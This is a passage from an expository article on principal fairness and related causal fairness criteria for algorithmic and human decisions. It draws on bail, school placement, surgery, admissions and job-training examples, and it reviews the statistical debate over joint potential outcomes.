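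*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), by much the same team, analyses a slightly updated version of the interim data. It finds that the score did affect the judge's decisions. The judge agreed with the recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and in about 75% after seeing it, an increase of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). The overall cash-bond rate hardly changed because the judge imposed more cash bonds where the score recommended them and fewer where it didn't.

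However, the judge's decisions did not become more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as an error if the judge imposes a cash bond on someone who would have behaved on a signature bond, or accepts a signature bond from someone who then offends. Researchers can observe only the second kind of error directly. The frequency of the first kind equals the share of people who would behave on a signature bond, which is unknown, minus the share who received one and did behave. The unknown share is the same in both halves of a randomised trial, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one half's error rate from the other's.

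The earlier counts for new crime imply that unnecessary cash bonds fell by 0.7 points and signature bonds followed by a new crime fell by 1.1 points. Total errors fell by about 1.7 points, with an interval of roughly −9 to +6. This calculation uses only Y(0), what people would do on a signature bond, and doesn't require monotonicity or any assumption about what the judge knew.

Automatically following the score's recommendations would have led to significantly higher error rates for missed court dates and violent crime than leaving the decisions to the judge, mostly because the score recommends cash bonds for too many people who would behave without one. The researchers also tried replacing the judge with a large language model, which did worse than the judge too. The language model test is the closest either field study comes to evaluating a modern AI system, but it measured accuracy, not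 principal fairness.

The 2024 analysis supports the conclusion that the score brought little benefit in Dane County, but it doesn't settle whether the wider gender gap was real. Answering that question would require the remaining cases and probably data from other places. The team has said it is running similar trials elsewhere.

### Test scores and Dutch teachers

The study by Ichino and colleagues, first released in November 2025, is also about human judgement, in this case informed by a test. In March, Dutch teachers recommend each pupil in the last year of primary school for one of nine secondary-school levels. In May, the pupils take a computer-marked standardised test. If a pupil's score points to a higher level than the teacher recommended, the teacher must by law reconsider the recommendation but doesn't have to change it.

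The researchers considered the 197,527 pupils who started secondary school in 2015 and 2016 and whose teachers had not already recommended them for the top level. They compared pupils who scored exactly at the cutoff for reconsideration with pupils who scored one point below it, about 27,700 in all. Luck mostly determined which side of the cutoff these pupils fell on. The two groups were similar in sex, immigrant background, household income and six other characteristics. The researchers also adjusted for how strict each school's original recommendations were, because pupils at strict schools are more likely to score above their cutoff.

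As in Dane County, chance determined what information the decision-maker had, and the decision-maker could ignore it, as most teachers did. At the cutoff, teachers raised the recommendations of 3.5% to 19.5% of pupils, depending on the level and year. They can occasionally make an exception for pupils below the cutoff, and one point below it they raised at most 2.4%.

The outcome is whether a pupil finishes at a higher level than the teacher first recommended. Raising the recommendation changes that outcome for "helpable" pupils but not for "always high" or "always low" pupils. The researchers assume there are no "rebels", who would reach the higher level only if the teacher did not recommend it.

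The chance to reconsider added at least 6 percentage points to the share of helpable pupils who received a higher recommendation. The increase was about the same for always-high pupils, who benefit because they avoid changing schools or levels later. But it was at least 7 points for always-low pupils, who start at a level they won't complete if they receive a higher recommendation.

These are lower bounds, so the true effects could differ more between strata, but as they stand they provide no evidence that teachers could tell which pupils would benefit. Similarly, the judge in the court study seemed to treat women more leniently whatever their stratum. Ichino and colleagues suggest that primary teachers are generous because they bear none of the consequences when a pupil later has to move down. They still judge the policy worthwhile, since the temporary harm to misplaced pupils would outweigh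 the lifetime benefit to the others only if it were given unrealistic weight.

The fairness result is more encouraging than that of the court study. Before the test, among pupils who could complete a harder level, teachers were less likely to recommend it to immigrant pupils than to native pupils, and less likely to recommend it to poorer pupils than to better-off ones. Letting teachers respond to test scores narrowed both gaps. Teachers may have underestimated the immigrant and poorer pupils, then reconsidered when they saw the scores.

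The finding applies to pupils near the cutoff and to a rule that only allows teachers to raise a recommendation. A test that could also lower recommendations might affect the same pupils quite differently. The exclusion restriction is also less secure than in court, because pupils may learn that they did well and work harder even if the teacher doesn't change the recommendation. The researchers found similar results when they replaced that assumption with others.

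### The objection to joint potential outcomes

Statisticians discussed the Dane County paper at a Royal Statistical Society meeting in February 2022, and some objected to the whole approach. Stensrud, Didelez and Sarvet (2023), in *Discussion of ‘Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making’*, wrote that its quantities "rely on notions and assumptions for which we cannot ever obtain empirical evidence".

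Stensrud and colleagues are concerned about the use of *joint* potential outcomes, meaning what the same person would do under both decisions. Even an ideal experiment can't show how many people would offend under both. They propose quantities that refer to one decision at a time, such as "failed detention", when the judge detains someone who then offends anyway. Researchers can count these directly in a trial. If a cash bond is treated as detention, failed detentions for new crime made up 5.6% of Dane County cases without the score and 6.0% with it.

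The statistician Philip Dawid also rejected principal stratification, evidently considering it "totally misguided". He remarked that some of its proponents had won the 2021 Nobel prize in economics. He recommended asking whether the judge should see the score and how the judge should use the available information. To answer the first question, he would compare decisions and outcomes with and without the score.

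The trial's researchers, Imai, Jiang and colleagues, answered in *Reply to the discussants of “Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making”* (2023). If the score makes the judge harsher and crime falls, Dawid's comparison would show both effects, but not whether the judge had also detained many people who would never have offended. Imai and colleagues argue that a judge's goal is to prevent crime without unnecessary harshness, and that this goal can't be defined without both potential outcomes. They also argue that if someone would have offended whatever the judge did, it isn't clear that detaining them was a failure.

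They reply to the charge that their assumptions are untestable by arguing that the trial's design guarantees randomisation and the exclusion restriction. This is convincing for randomisation but less so for the exclusion restriction, because they admit in their paper that the score might influence release conditions that they didn't analyse. They base monotonicity on knowledge of how courts work. They also point out that many researchers assume something even stronger, but that is not evidence that monotonicity holds. Unconfoundedness would hold if the analysts had all the information that the judge used, so the team is collecting court transcripts.

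Stensrud and colleagues asked why the trial compared all men with all women in a stratum instead of using conditional principal fairness. Imai and colleagues answered that policymakers and society, not statisticians, should choose the covariates. Others at the meeting asked how far results from one county would apply elsewhere, and one objected to randomising in a court at all.

### One detained person who did not offend

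Suppose a judge detains someone who then commits no crime. The example of two groups with identical records shows what each side can say about whether the detention was necessary. In Group B, the judge detained 41 of 100 people. Of those, 16 offended and 25 did not, and this person is one of the 25.

Imai and colleagues are right that failed detention doesn't help, because it counts only the 16 who offended. It treats the other 25 alike, whether detention stopped them from offending or they would never have offended.

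Dawid's comparison also records this case as one detention and no crime, whatever the reason. Over many cases, however, it is more informative than the reply implies. Suppose that giving the judge a score leads to ten more detentions and four fewer crimes. If detention never causes crime, the judge must have detained a net four more preventable people, and the other six detentions prevented nothing. An agency deciding whether to adopt the score could weigh the ten detentions against the four crimes without knowing anyone's stratum.

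Principal stratification gives an answer about the 25 people, but much of that answer depends on monotonicity, the assumption that detention never causes crime. Under that assumption, 5 of them are preventable and 20 are safe. In the alternative version of Group B, which includes a backlash stratum, 15 are preventable and 10 are safe. Without monotonicity, the number of necessary detentions among the 25 could be anything from 5 to 21. The objection is right here too, because no evidence could establish which number is correct.

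An experiment could estimate how many of the 41 people the judge wanted to detain would have offended if released. After the judge announced each decision, the court would release a random few of them and observe their behaviour. In both versions of Group B, 21 of the 41 would have offended, so the other 20 detentions were unnecessary. This estimate requires only Y(0) and the judge's decision. The experiment could not estimate how many of the detained people *who did not offend* would also have behaved if released, because that requires both potential outcomes for the same people.

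Imai and colleagues therefore go too far if they mean that nobody can measure unnecessary detention without joint potential outcomes. In their 2024 analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, measure unnecessary cash bonds using Y(0) alone. They say they made this change to avoid additional assumptions.

The judge's decisions violate counterfactual equalized odds because, among people who would not offend if released, the judge detains 20% of those in Group A and 33% of those in Group B. An auditor could report this disparity without assuming monotonicity, since it is the same in both versions of Group B.

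An auditor needs joint potential outcomes to tell whether the judge treated *safe* people equally, or *preventable* people equally. The answers to both questions are opposite in the two versions of Group B. These comparisons are the extra detail that principal fairness offers, and its critics say nobody can check them.

How much this matters depends on how believable monotonicity is. In a court, the pressure to raise bail money makes a backlash stratum easy to imagine. In the Dutch schools, a "rebel" would have to be a pupil who finishes a harder level only because a teacher recommended an easier one. According to Ichino and colleagues, de Ree and colleagues allowed for such pupils in their own study of the reform and could not reject the hypothesis that there are none. That doesn't prove monotonicity, but the assumption seems considerably safer in the schools than in a bail hearing.

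## Designing a decision rule when response types are unknown

The Wisconsin and Dutch studies assessed decisions people had already made. An agency that builds its own decision rule may want the rule to satisfy principal fairness. But software has to rely on recorded features, such as an arrestee's criminal record, which don't show who is safe and who is preventable. Two arrestees with the same record may belong to different strata, yet a rule based on the record must give both the same chance of detention.

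### Turning the criterion into a constraint

Imai and Jiang deal with this by replacing each person's unknown stratum with a probability. Let δ(V) be a rule that detains (1) or releases (0) people on the basis of features V. Let e_r(V, A) be the share of people in group A with those features who belong to stratum r. By their Theorem 6, the rule's detention rate within a stratum is

Pr{δ(V) = 1 | R = r, A} = E{e_r(V, A) · δ(V) | A} / E{e_r(V, A) | A}

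where E is an average over the group. This is an ordinary detention rate, except that each person counts in proportion to their chance of belonging to the stratum. The designer estimates those chances from past cases, much as an auditor estimates the size of the strata, so the method again needs unconfoundedness, overlap and monotonicity.

Suppose a court's software sees only whether an arrestee has a short or a long record. Group A is the group from the earlier estimates, and Group C is new:

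| | Group A, short record | Group A, long record | Group C, short record | Group C, long record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Preventable | 15 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Dangerous | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| All | 65 | 35 | 75 | 25 |

A rule might detain everyone with a long record and nobody else. In Group A, 43% of people with long records are preventable, compared with 30% of the whole group, which makes them 1.43 times as likely to be preventable as the group average. They make up 35% of the group, so the rule detains 0.35 × 1.43, or 50%, of preventable people. In Group C, people with long records are no more likely than others to be preventable, so the rule detains 25% of preventable people, the same as the share of the group with long records. In both groups the rule detains every dangerous person and no safe people, but it detains preventable people twice as often in Group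 A as in Group C.

The designer looks for the rule that best serves the court's aims while requiring these weighted rates to match in every stratum. Imai and Jiang suggest adding the weights to existing methods for learning rules under parity constraints. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that this search is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, if the features take a limited number of values and the designer knows how they relate to the potential outcomes.

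The resulting rule may not be very useful, however. In the example, every safe person has a short record, so the software must detain the same share of people with short records in both groups. Every dangerous person has a long record, so the same applies to long records. But half of the preventable people in Group A have short records, compared with three-quarters in Group C. Their detention rates can match only if the software detains people with short and long records equally often. The only rules that satisfy principal fairness here are therefore lotteries that ignore the record. Software that uses more features may be able to satisfy it with a more useful rule.

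### The surgery example

*Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* uses an invented example about cancer surgery to criticise principal fairness. The unwanted outcome is death within two years, and the clinicians can operate on half their patients. They know each patient's sex and illness severity, w, which ranges from 0 to 1. Half the patients are men, who tend to be more severely ill. The density of w is 2w among men and 2(1 − w) among women.

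Patients also differ in resilience, which nobody can measure and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A patient survives without surgery if their resilience exceeds 0.5 + w/5, and with surgery if it exceeds 0.5 + w/5 − w/3. Surgery saves the patients whose resilience falls between these two levels, and they make up w/3 of those at severity w, whatever their sex. Surgery never kills anyone in this model, so monotonicity holds.

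If the clinicians could see resilience, they would operate only on patients whom surgery would save. If there were too many of these patients to treat, operating on the same share of the men and women among them would be a natural way to be fair. According to the paper, this appealing idea motivates principal fairness. But the clinicians see only severity, so they operate on everyone whose severity is above 1/2. Men and women with the same severity benefit equally on average and receive the same treatment.

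Nevertheless, the clinicians operate on 7/8 of the men whom surgery would save and only 1/2 of the women. To get these fractions, multiply the share saved at each severity by the density and add up. Among men, the total share whom surgery would save is

∫₀¹ (w/3) · 2w dw = 2/9

and the part above the threshold is

∫_{1/2}^{1} (w/3) · 2w dw = 7/36

which is 7/8 of the total. Among women, the total is

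∫₀¹ (w/3) · 2(1 − w) dw = 1/9

and the part above the threshold is 1/18, or half. With 900 patients of each sex, surgery would save 200 men and 100 women, and the clinicians operate on 175 of those men and 50 of those women.

The gap arises because the women whom surgery would save are more often mildly ill than the men it would save, and the clinicians don't operate on mild cases of either sex. This is an example of *infra-marginality*. Patients at the threshold are alike in both groups, but a group's treatment rate also depends on how many of its members are far above or below the threshold. Imai and Jiang use the term more broadly, for cases where a criterion holds among people with the same covariates but fails overall. They regard this as unavoidable and accept that it affects their own criterion as well as the other statistical criteria.

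### Comparing people with equal expected benefit

The paper's alternative, *benefit fairness*, compares people who can expect to gain equally from the intervention. The expected benefit for people with features X is the reduction in their risk of the unwanted outcome:

Δ(X) = Pr{Y(0) = 1 | X} − Pr{Y(1) = 1 | X}

Benefit fairness requires that, at each level of Δ, the decision not depend on the protected attribute:

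Pr(D | Δ, A) = Pr(D | Δ)

To satisfy it, the clinicians calculate Δ for each kind of patient and operate in descending order of Δ until they reach capacity. If they can't operate on everyone in the last group with the same Δ, they choose among that group by lottery, with the same odds for men and women. The paper proves that no other rule using the same features and capacity saves more lives. Estimating Δ requires only the average outcome under each decision, so the method doesn't need monotonicity and avoids the dispute over joint potential outcomes.

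In the surgery example, Δ is w/3, so the single threshold satisfies benefit fairness. With this threshold, the clinicians operate on 75% of men but only 25% of women, because 1 − (1/2)² of men and (1/2)² of women have a severity above 1/2. Benefit fairness, which the paper describes as a minimal requirement, permits this gap.

Whether the gap is unjust depends partly on its cause. In the paper's story, women have regular screening tests, so doctors diagnose them earlier. Clinicians who consider it unfair to let this reduce women's access to surgery can estimate each woman's benefit as if women's illness were as advanced as men's, while keeping the order of severity among women the same. They then operate on the patients with the highest adjusted benefit. Alternatively, they can cap the gap in treatment rates. The table compares these options for 900 men, 900 women and 900 operations, using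 figures worked out from the example's formulas:

| Rule | Men treated | Women treated | Men treated, among those surgery would save | Women treated, among those surgery would save | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One severity threshold | 75% | 25% | 88% | 50% | 225 |
| Gap in treatment rates capped at 20 points | 60% | 40% | 75% | 69% | 219 |
| Equal rates among people surgery would save | 57% | 43% | 72% | 72% | 217 |
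| Adjusted benefit | 50% | 50% | 65% | 79% | 209 |
| Principal fairness in every stratum | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 150 |

Equalising treatment rates between the men and women whom surgery would save reduces the number of lives saved by eight. Full principal fairness reduces it by 75, because treatment rates must also match among patients who would survive anyway and among those who would die anyway. The rule that saves 217 lives does not meet these added requirements, since clinicians following it operate on 52% of the men who would survive anyway and 38% of the women. In this model, all three requirements can hold only if clinicians operate on the same share of every stratum. The patients they choose are then no more likely to benefit than the rest, so surgery saves as many lives as it would if patients were chosen by lottery.

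*Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* also applies benefit fairness to the records of 50,827 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, where doctors had put 5,404 (10.6%) on mechanical ventilators. The paper sorted patients into ten bands by estimated benefit and found that doctors had ventilated women less often than men in every band. The overall gap was 2.2 percentage points. Giving the same number of ventilators to the patients with the highest estimated benefit would have cut the gap to about 0.9 points, most of which arose because men were more severely ill. These figures are only suggestive, because the outcome was blood oxygen over three hours rather than survival, and the estimates adjust only for age, sex and three measures of illness, whereas doctors at the bedside surely noticed more.

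A more basic weakness of benefit fairness is that it depends on what the decision-maker chooses to measure. If the clinicians in the surgery example measured severity only in men, every woman would have the same estimated benefit, the female average of 1/9. The clinicians would operate on the 800 men with a higher estimated benefit, then give the remaining 100 operations to women by lottery. This satisfies benefit fairness, which compares men and women only at equal estimated benefit. Comparing them within strata would reveal that the clinicians operate on 96% of the men whom surgery would save but 11% of the women whom it would save.

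### A rule that every decision-maker would reject

Beyond the surgery example, Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a general result about conditional principal fairness, which includes the unconditional version. For almost every population that meets certain conditions, any rule that satisfies the criterion is *strongly Pareto dominated*. This means that there is another rule, within the same limit on places, that every decision-maker in a broad class would prefer.

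Their example is college admissions, where D = 1 is admission and Y = 1 is a wanted outcome, graduating from any college. Each decision-maker values admitting an applicant with features x at

u(x) = Pr{Y(1) = 1 | X = x} + λ · 1(applicant belongs to the target group)

where the last term adds λ for applicants from an under-represented race. Decision-makers can disagree about λ, which is zero for someone who cares only about graduation and large for someone who cares a great deal about diversity. The theorem allows other utilities too, provided that everyone agrees on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants *within* each group.

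The other conditions concern the population. The values u(x) must be spread out smoothly, without large numbers of people sharing the same value. This rules out perfect knowledge. If the clinicians in the surgery example could see each patient's stratum, the expected benefit would take only two values and the theorem wouldn't apply. Each group must be able to include people worth admitting. The chosen covariates W must take a limited number of values, and every group must be able to include people with each value. "Almost every" is a technical term, which roughly means that a population chosen at random would have no chance of being an exception.

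To illustrate the theorem, Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants. Those in the target group had fewer educational opportunities on average, which lowered their preparation for college and their test scores. The college saw only race and test score. For each of several causal fairness criteria, including principal fairness, the researchers found the best admissions rule that satisfied it, with λ set to 1/4. In every case, some other rule produced more graduates and admitted more applicants from the target group. The simulation shows that a fairness criterion can disadvantage the people it is supposed to protect, but the size of the disadvantage depends on invented relationships between race, preparation and scores.

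The proof begins with the fact that everyone agrees on the ranking within each group. A rule that isn't dominated must therefore admit people from the top of each group down, so it sets one cutoff per group. If rates must be equal in one stratum, one group's cutoff determines the others', and the limit on places then leaves at most one candidate rule. That rule must also produce equal rates in every other stratum. Moving a few people in another stratum across a cutoff would upset that equality, so it can hold only by coincidence. In the surgery example, the candidate is the rule that saves 217 lives, with severity cutoffs of about 0.65 for men and 0.35 for women. It equalises treatment rates among patients whom surgery would save, but not in the other strata.

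This argument does not depend on potential outcomes. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, which uses observed outcomes, so the theorem is no reason to return to that measure. A less demanding criterion, *counterfactual predictive parity*, can avoid a dominated rule. It requires only that, among rejected applicants, the same share of each group would have graduated if admitted. But even this criterion leads to a dominated rule in some common cases where the target group has a lower average chance of graduating.

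### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem applies only to rules that satisfy the criterion exactly, and it doesn't show how much better the alternative would be. In the court example with short and long records, exact equality allowed only lotteries. If the court accepted gaps of up to ten percentage points, its software could detain 40% of people with long records and nobody with a short one. It would then detain 20% of preventable people in Group A and 10% in Group C, with equal rates in the other strata. Some tolerance is probably unavoidable, since a designer has to estimate the strata.

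The theorem also doesn't show that principal fairness is a bad *measurement*. If a court detains 20% of safe people in one group and 33% in another, the gap is worth investigating even if closing it completely would be a mistake. Such a gap can have an innocent explanation, as in the surgery example, or point to a serious fault, as in the version where severity is measured only in men. But if a regulator penalised every gap, developers would design their systems to avoid the penalty, and the measurement would become a constraint again.

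The result also depends on which decision-makers the theorem includes. Suppose one admissions officer ranks applicants by their chance of graduating, and another by how much admission would *raise* that chance. If they disagree about two applicants from the same group, there may be no alternative that both prefer. The utilities also give no weight to equal treatment for its own sake. Someone who values it could reasonably accept fewer graduates to achieve it, although in the surgery example they would have to accept 75 more deaths.

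The better rule may also need a different cutoff for each group. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, note that the law may forbid rules that depend on a protected attribute. A college that can't use race in admissions may therefore be unable to adopt the rule that everyone would prefer. Under the theorem, any rule within the limit on places is feasible, whether or not it is legal.

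Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather drop the constraint and choose the rule with the best expected consequences, including any preference for diversity in the utility. They acknowledge that this requires estimating what each decision would do and agreeing on how much different outcomes matter. This approach seems clearly right in the surgery example, because almost everyone values the lives saved. It is harder to apply in court, where officials would have to decide how many needless detentions are worth one prevented crime.

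Wilms and Heitz take a middle course, treating fairness as a second objective that a designer can pursue to any degree. They don't consider principal fairness, but their approach would suit it. A designer could plot the best result achievable at each size of gap, as the surgery table does for a few rules, and let the agency choose. When fairness is itself an objective, the best perfectly fair rule is never dominated, because no other rule is both as fair and more effective.

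Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) add fairness of outcomes as a third objective in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*. They look for rules that treat similar people in different groups alike, produce similar outcomes for them and still serve the decision-maker's aims. These goals can conflict. Suppose a training programme raises employment from 40% to 60% in one group and from 30% to 50% in another. An agency can equalise employment at 50% by training half of the first group and all of the second. Training the same share of both groups, however, always leaves a gap of ten percentage points. Bian and colleagues tested their method on motor insurance and entrepreneurship training data, and report that it improved both kinds of fairness with a modest loss of revenue.

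The trade-off can also disappear if the designer changes what the system predicts. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (Zhang, Ying and Miao, 2026) proposes predicting the decision each person *deserves* instead of the one officials made. It assumes that this decision doesn't depend on the protected attribute among people with the same relevant characteristics, so an accurate prediction of it is fair by definition. The disagreement is then about what people deserve.

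### Whether every stratum matters

Much of the loss in utility under principal fairness comes from requiring equality in every stratum at once. Blandin and Kash (2021), in *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities*, object that some strata may be irrelevant to fairness. For example, they see no reason to equalise release rates among dangerous arrestees, because releasing a dangerous person is a bad outcome.

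Their own criterion is based on what counts as a good result for the person and for the decision-maker. A person is "qualified" if some available decision would be good for both, and qualified people in each group must have the same chance of a good result. In court, the arrestee wants release and the judge wants no new crime, so the qualified people are those who would not offend if released, which means the safe and backlash strata together. The criterion amounts to half of counterfactual equalized odds. It doesn't require separate estimates of the two strata, so it doesn't need the monotonicity assumption.

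Blandin and Kash illustrate it with invented figures for two groups of 500:

| Stratum | First group, released | Second group, released |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Backlash | 20 of 60 (33%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Preventable | 10 of 90 (11%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| Dangerous | 30 of 150 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Among people who committed no crime, the judge released 60% in both groups, so an auditor who compared only those people would find no disparity. Among people who would not offend if released, the judge released 69% of the first group and 75% of the second, which violates the new criterion. But the criterion does not cover the largest gap in the table, which is among preventable people. If the judge had released 35 of the first group's 60 backlash people instead of 20, with no other changes, the first group's 69% would rise to 75%, matching the second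 group's, and the decisions would satisfy the criterion. The judge would still have detained 89% of preventable people in one group and 50% in the other.

There is also reason to require equality among dangerous people, even though detaining them prevents no new crime. If a judge jailed 90% of dangerous people of one race and 50% of another, the difference would burden the first group without any reduction in crime to justify it. In surgery, by contrast, operating on someone who would survive anyway burdens the patient, so few people would complain that their group received too few of these operations. Equality among the patients whom surgery would save matters far more, and in the example requiring it would lead to eight additional deaths instead of 75. A designer could reasonably require equality only in the strata where an unequal decision would wrong somebody, but would have to defend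 that choice.

### When harming someone is worse than failing to help

Mistakes can also differ in cost. Blandin and Kash use 1,000 German loan records that come with a table of costs: 1 for refusing an applicant who would have repaid, and 5 for lending to one who defaults. With these costs, a lender should approve only applicants whose chance of repaying is above 5/6.

Blandin and Kash compared two decision-tree models with two support vector machines. The support vector machines were more accurate and treated men and women more fairly by the usual measures. The decision trees cost less, and they were fairer when a good result meant not defaulting on a loan, so the choice of costs reversed the ranking. But this fairness measure has an obvious flaw. It counts a refusal as acceptable even for people who would have repaid, so a lender could get a perfect score by refusing everyone.

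Measuring the effect on people can also lead to odd rules. Wilms and Heitz find that when a decision can help some people and harm others, the best trade-off between fairness and the decision-maker's aims sometimes means choosing the people in a group who are *least* likely to succeed. Such a rule may narrow the gap between groups, but it is hard to defend to the better candidates it passes over.

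In the loan data, the costs concern wrong predictions. The problem is harder when the intervention itself can cause the unwanted outcome. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* proves that the expected benefit Δ equals the share of people whom the intervention helps minus the share whom it harms. Benefit fairness therefore counts a death that surgery causes as exactly cancelling a death that it prevents. Many doctors would consider the first worse. If harm counts k times as much as help, the value of treating people with given features is

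(share helped) − k · (share harmed) = Δ − (k − 1) · (share harmed)

In Wu and Wang's example, a treatment raises survival from 40% to 60%. Suppose each death it causes counts k times as much as each life it saves. If the treatment saves 20% of patients and kills nobody, its value is 20 points whatever k is. If it saves 50% and kills 30%, its value is −10 points when k is 2. By the paper's bounds, the share harmed could be anything from 0% to 40%, so a doctor could recommend the treatment regardless of the true figure only if k were at most 1.5.

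The possibility of harm also affects fairness between groups. A treatment might save 20% of men and kill none, but save 50% of women and kill 30%. The net gain is 20 percentage points in both groups, so benefit fairness would require doctors to treat them at the same rate, even though women would run a much greater risk. Principal fairness distinguishes people a treatment helps from people it harms, so in theory it could account for this difference. However, Imai and Jiang's weights depend on monotonicity, which means the treatment harms nobody, so a designer who uses their method must assume that the difference doesn't exist.

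## Systems that advise or nudge

The surgery and admissions examples assume that the rule's decision is always carried out. Many AI systems only send a recommendation, a reminder or a ranked list, and somebody else chooses whether to act on it. Such a system can treat two groups identically and still benefit one of them much more.

### The message, the act and the outcome

Suppose a public employment service uses software to choose which job seekers to email about a training course. Z is 1 if the software sends a person the email and 0 if it doesn't. T is 1 if the person takes the course. Y is 1 if they are still unemployed a year later. The service controls Z but not T.

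Job seekers belong to one of four take-up types:

| Take-up type | With the email | Without the email | Statisticians' name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts | Takes the course | Takes the course | Always-taker |
| Acts only if prompted | Takes the course | Doesn't | Complier |
| Never acts | Doesn't | Doesn't | Never-taker |
| Acts only if not prompted | Doesn't | Takes the course | Defier |

They correspond to the four types of patient in the drug trial, with the email in place of the offer of a drug.

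A person's take-up type describes whether they would enrol with and without the email, while their principal stratum based on employment describes whether they would be employed with and without the course. Two people may both enrol only if emailed, yet the course may get one of them a job and make no difference to the other's employment. The four take-up types and four employment-based strata give 16 combinations, assuming the email affects employment only through the course (the exclusion restriction). If the email could also prompt someone to look for work sooner, there would be 64.

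Software can also advise *against* acting, which is different from giving no advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, consider a hiring manager who may receive a recommendation to hire, a recommendation not to hire, or no recommendation. That makes eight possible patterns of response, including odd ones such as hiring the applicant without advice but rejecting them after either recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a recommendation can only move the manager towards what it recommends. This leaves four patterns: the manager would hire the applicant regardless of the advice, reject them regardless, hire them unless advised not to, or hire them only if advised to.

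### Equal recommendations, unequal benefit

In an invented example, Groups A and B each contain 100 job seekers, and software emails a random half of each group about a course. In each group, 30 people will find work whether or not they take the course, 40 will find work only if they take it, and 30 will stay unemployed either way. The course is equally useful to both groups, but fewer people in Group B respond to the email, perhaps because more of them lack childcare. A person's take-up type (whether they would take the course with the email and without it) is unrelated to what the course would do for them.

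| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the course | 10 | 10 |
| Take it only if emailed | 60 | 20 |
| Never take it | 30 | 70 |
| Received the email | 50 | 50 |
| Took the course | 40 | 20 |
| Found work because of the email | 12 | 4 |
| Still unemployed after a year | 54 | 62 |

Whether this satisfies principal fairness depends on what counts as the decision D.

If the *email* is the decision, an auditor sorts people by whether they would be unemployed with and without the email. The preventable stratum then contains only people whom the course would help and who would take it only if emailed. Group A has 24 such people and Group B has 8. The software emailed half of the people in every stratum in both groups, so it satisfies principal fairness exactly.

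This version of the criterion treats people's responsiveness as a fact about them. The course would help 28 people in Group B who never enrol, but the auditor has to put them in the same stratum as people it could not help. The software could stop emailing that stratum in both groups and still satisfy the criterion.

If *taking the course* is the decision, the auditor sorts people by what the course would do for them. The course would help 40 people in each group, and 16 of them took it in Group A, compared with 8 in Group B. The rates in the other strata are also 40% for Group A and 20% for Group B, so the service fails the fairness criterion.

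The service can't satisfy both versions here. Even if it emailed everyone in Group B, only 30% would take the course. To get the same rate in Group A, it would have to email only a third of that group, so the emails would be unequal. If the course has just 60 places, this might be reasonable, because the service would still fill them and get the same number of people into work. If places are unlimited, withholding emails from Group A would only keep people in that group unemployed, and the service would do better to telephone people in Group B or offer them childcare.

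Equal messages can also reduce help for people who need more of it. *Fairness-aware design of nudging policies under stochasticity and prejudices* (2026) simulates a planner who nudges people of differing receptiveness. Without a fairness requirement, the planner gave disadvantaged people stronger early nudges. Adding a fairness requirement, especially one of equality, tended to reduce the average nudge.

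Evidence about the effect of the email is usually better than evidence about the effect of the course. The service can randomise its emails, and estimating their effect doesn't require the exclusion restriction, because any effect of the email counts. But people choose whether to take a course, and those who do may be more motivated and more likely to find work anyway. Without further assumptions, randomising the emails reveals the effect of the course only on people who take it because of the email, who make up a fifth of Group B.

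### When an official acts on the advice

Sometimes the person a system advises is an official deciding about somebody else, such as a judge who is given a risk score. Imai and Jiang argue that the auditor must then examine the official's decisions, because these are what affect people. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) likewise argues that fair advice does not guarantee fair decisions unless the official strictly follows it. It cites an online experiment by Green and Chen in which participants were more likely to rate a defendant as riskier than the score indicated when the defendant was Black.

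Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, look for advice that can't make decisions less fair, whichever parts of it officials follow. Suppose loan officers approve 40% of the people who would repay in one group and 60% in another. Software that recommends approving 80% in both groups is fair on its own, but if the officers follow it only for the second group, the gap grows from 20 points to 40. If the software recommends 50% in both groups, the gap can't grow, whichever groups the officers follow it for.

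In general, for each kind of applicant, the software must recommend approval for the disadvantaged group at least as often as the officers grant it on their own, and for the other group at most as often. Its overall gap between the groups must also be no larger than the officers' gap. If the officers are already perfectly fair, the only advice that meets these conditions repeats what they would have done anyway.

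### Encouragement policies

An encouragement policy is a rule for choosing whom to prompt. Zhou (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, divides the effect of a prompt into two parts. *Responsiveness*, κ, is how much the prompt raises a person's chance of acting, and the *treatment effect*, τ, is how much acting improves the outcome. For people with features x, the expected benefit of a prompt is the product of the two:

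s(x) = κ(x) · τ(x)

An agency with a limited number of prompts gets the largest total benefit by sending them to the people with the highest s. Suppose a reminder raises one person's chance of attending a benefits interview by 10 percentage points, and attending is worth $500 to them. It raises another person's chance by 2 points, and attending is worth $1,000 to them. The first person's s is $50 and the second's is $20, so the first has priority, although the second would gain more from attending.

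Zhou warns that this kind of targeting can favour people who are merely easy to reach. In a stylised model, a feature such as a person's postcode affects how readily they respond but not how much they benefit. Ignoring that feature reduced the gap in encouragement between groups from 0.123 to 0.009 and lowered the total benefit by 1.4%.

The formula for s is valid only if the exclusion restriction holds, the act is unconfounded, and people respond to new prompts as they did to old ones.

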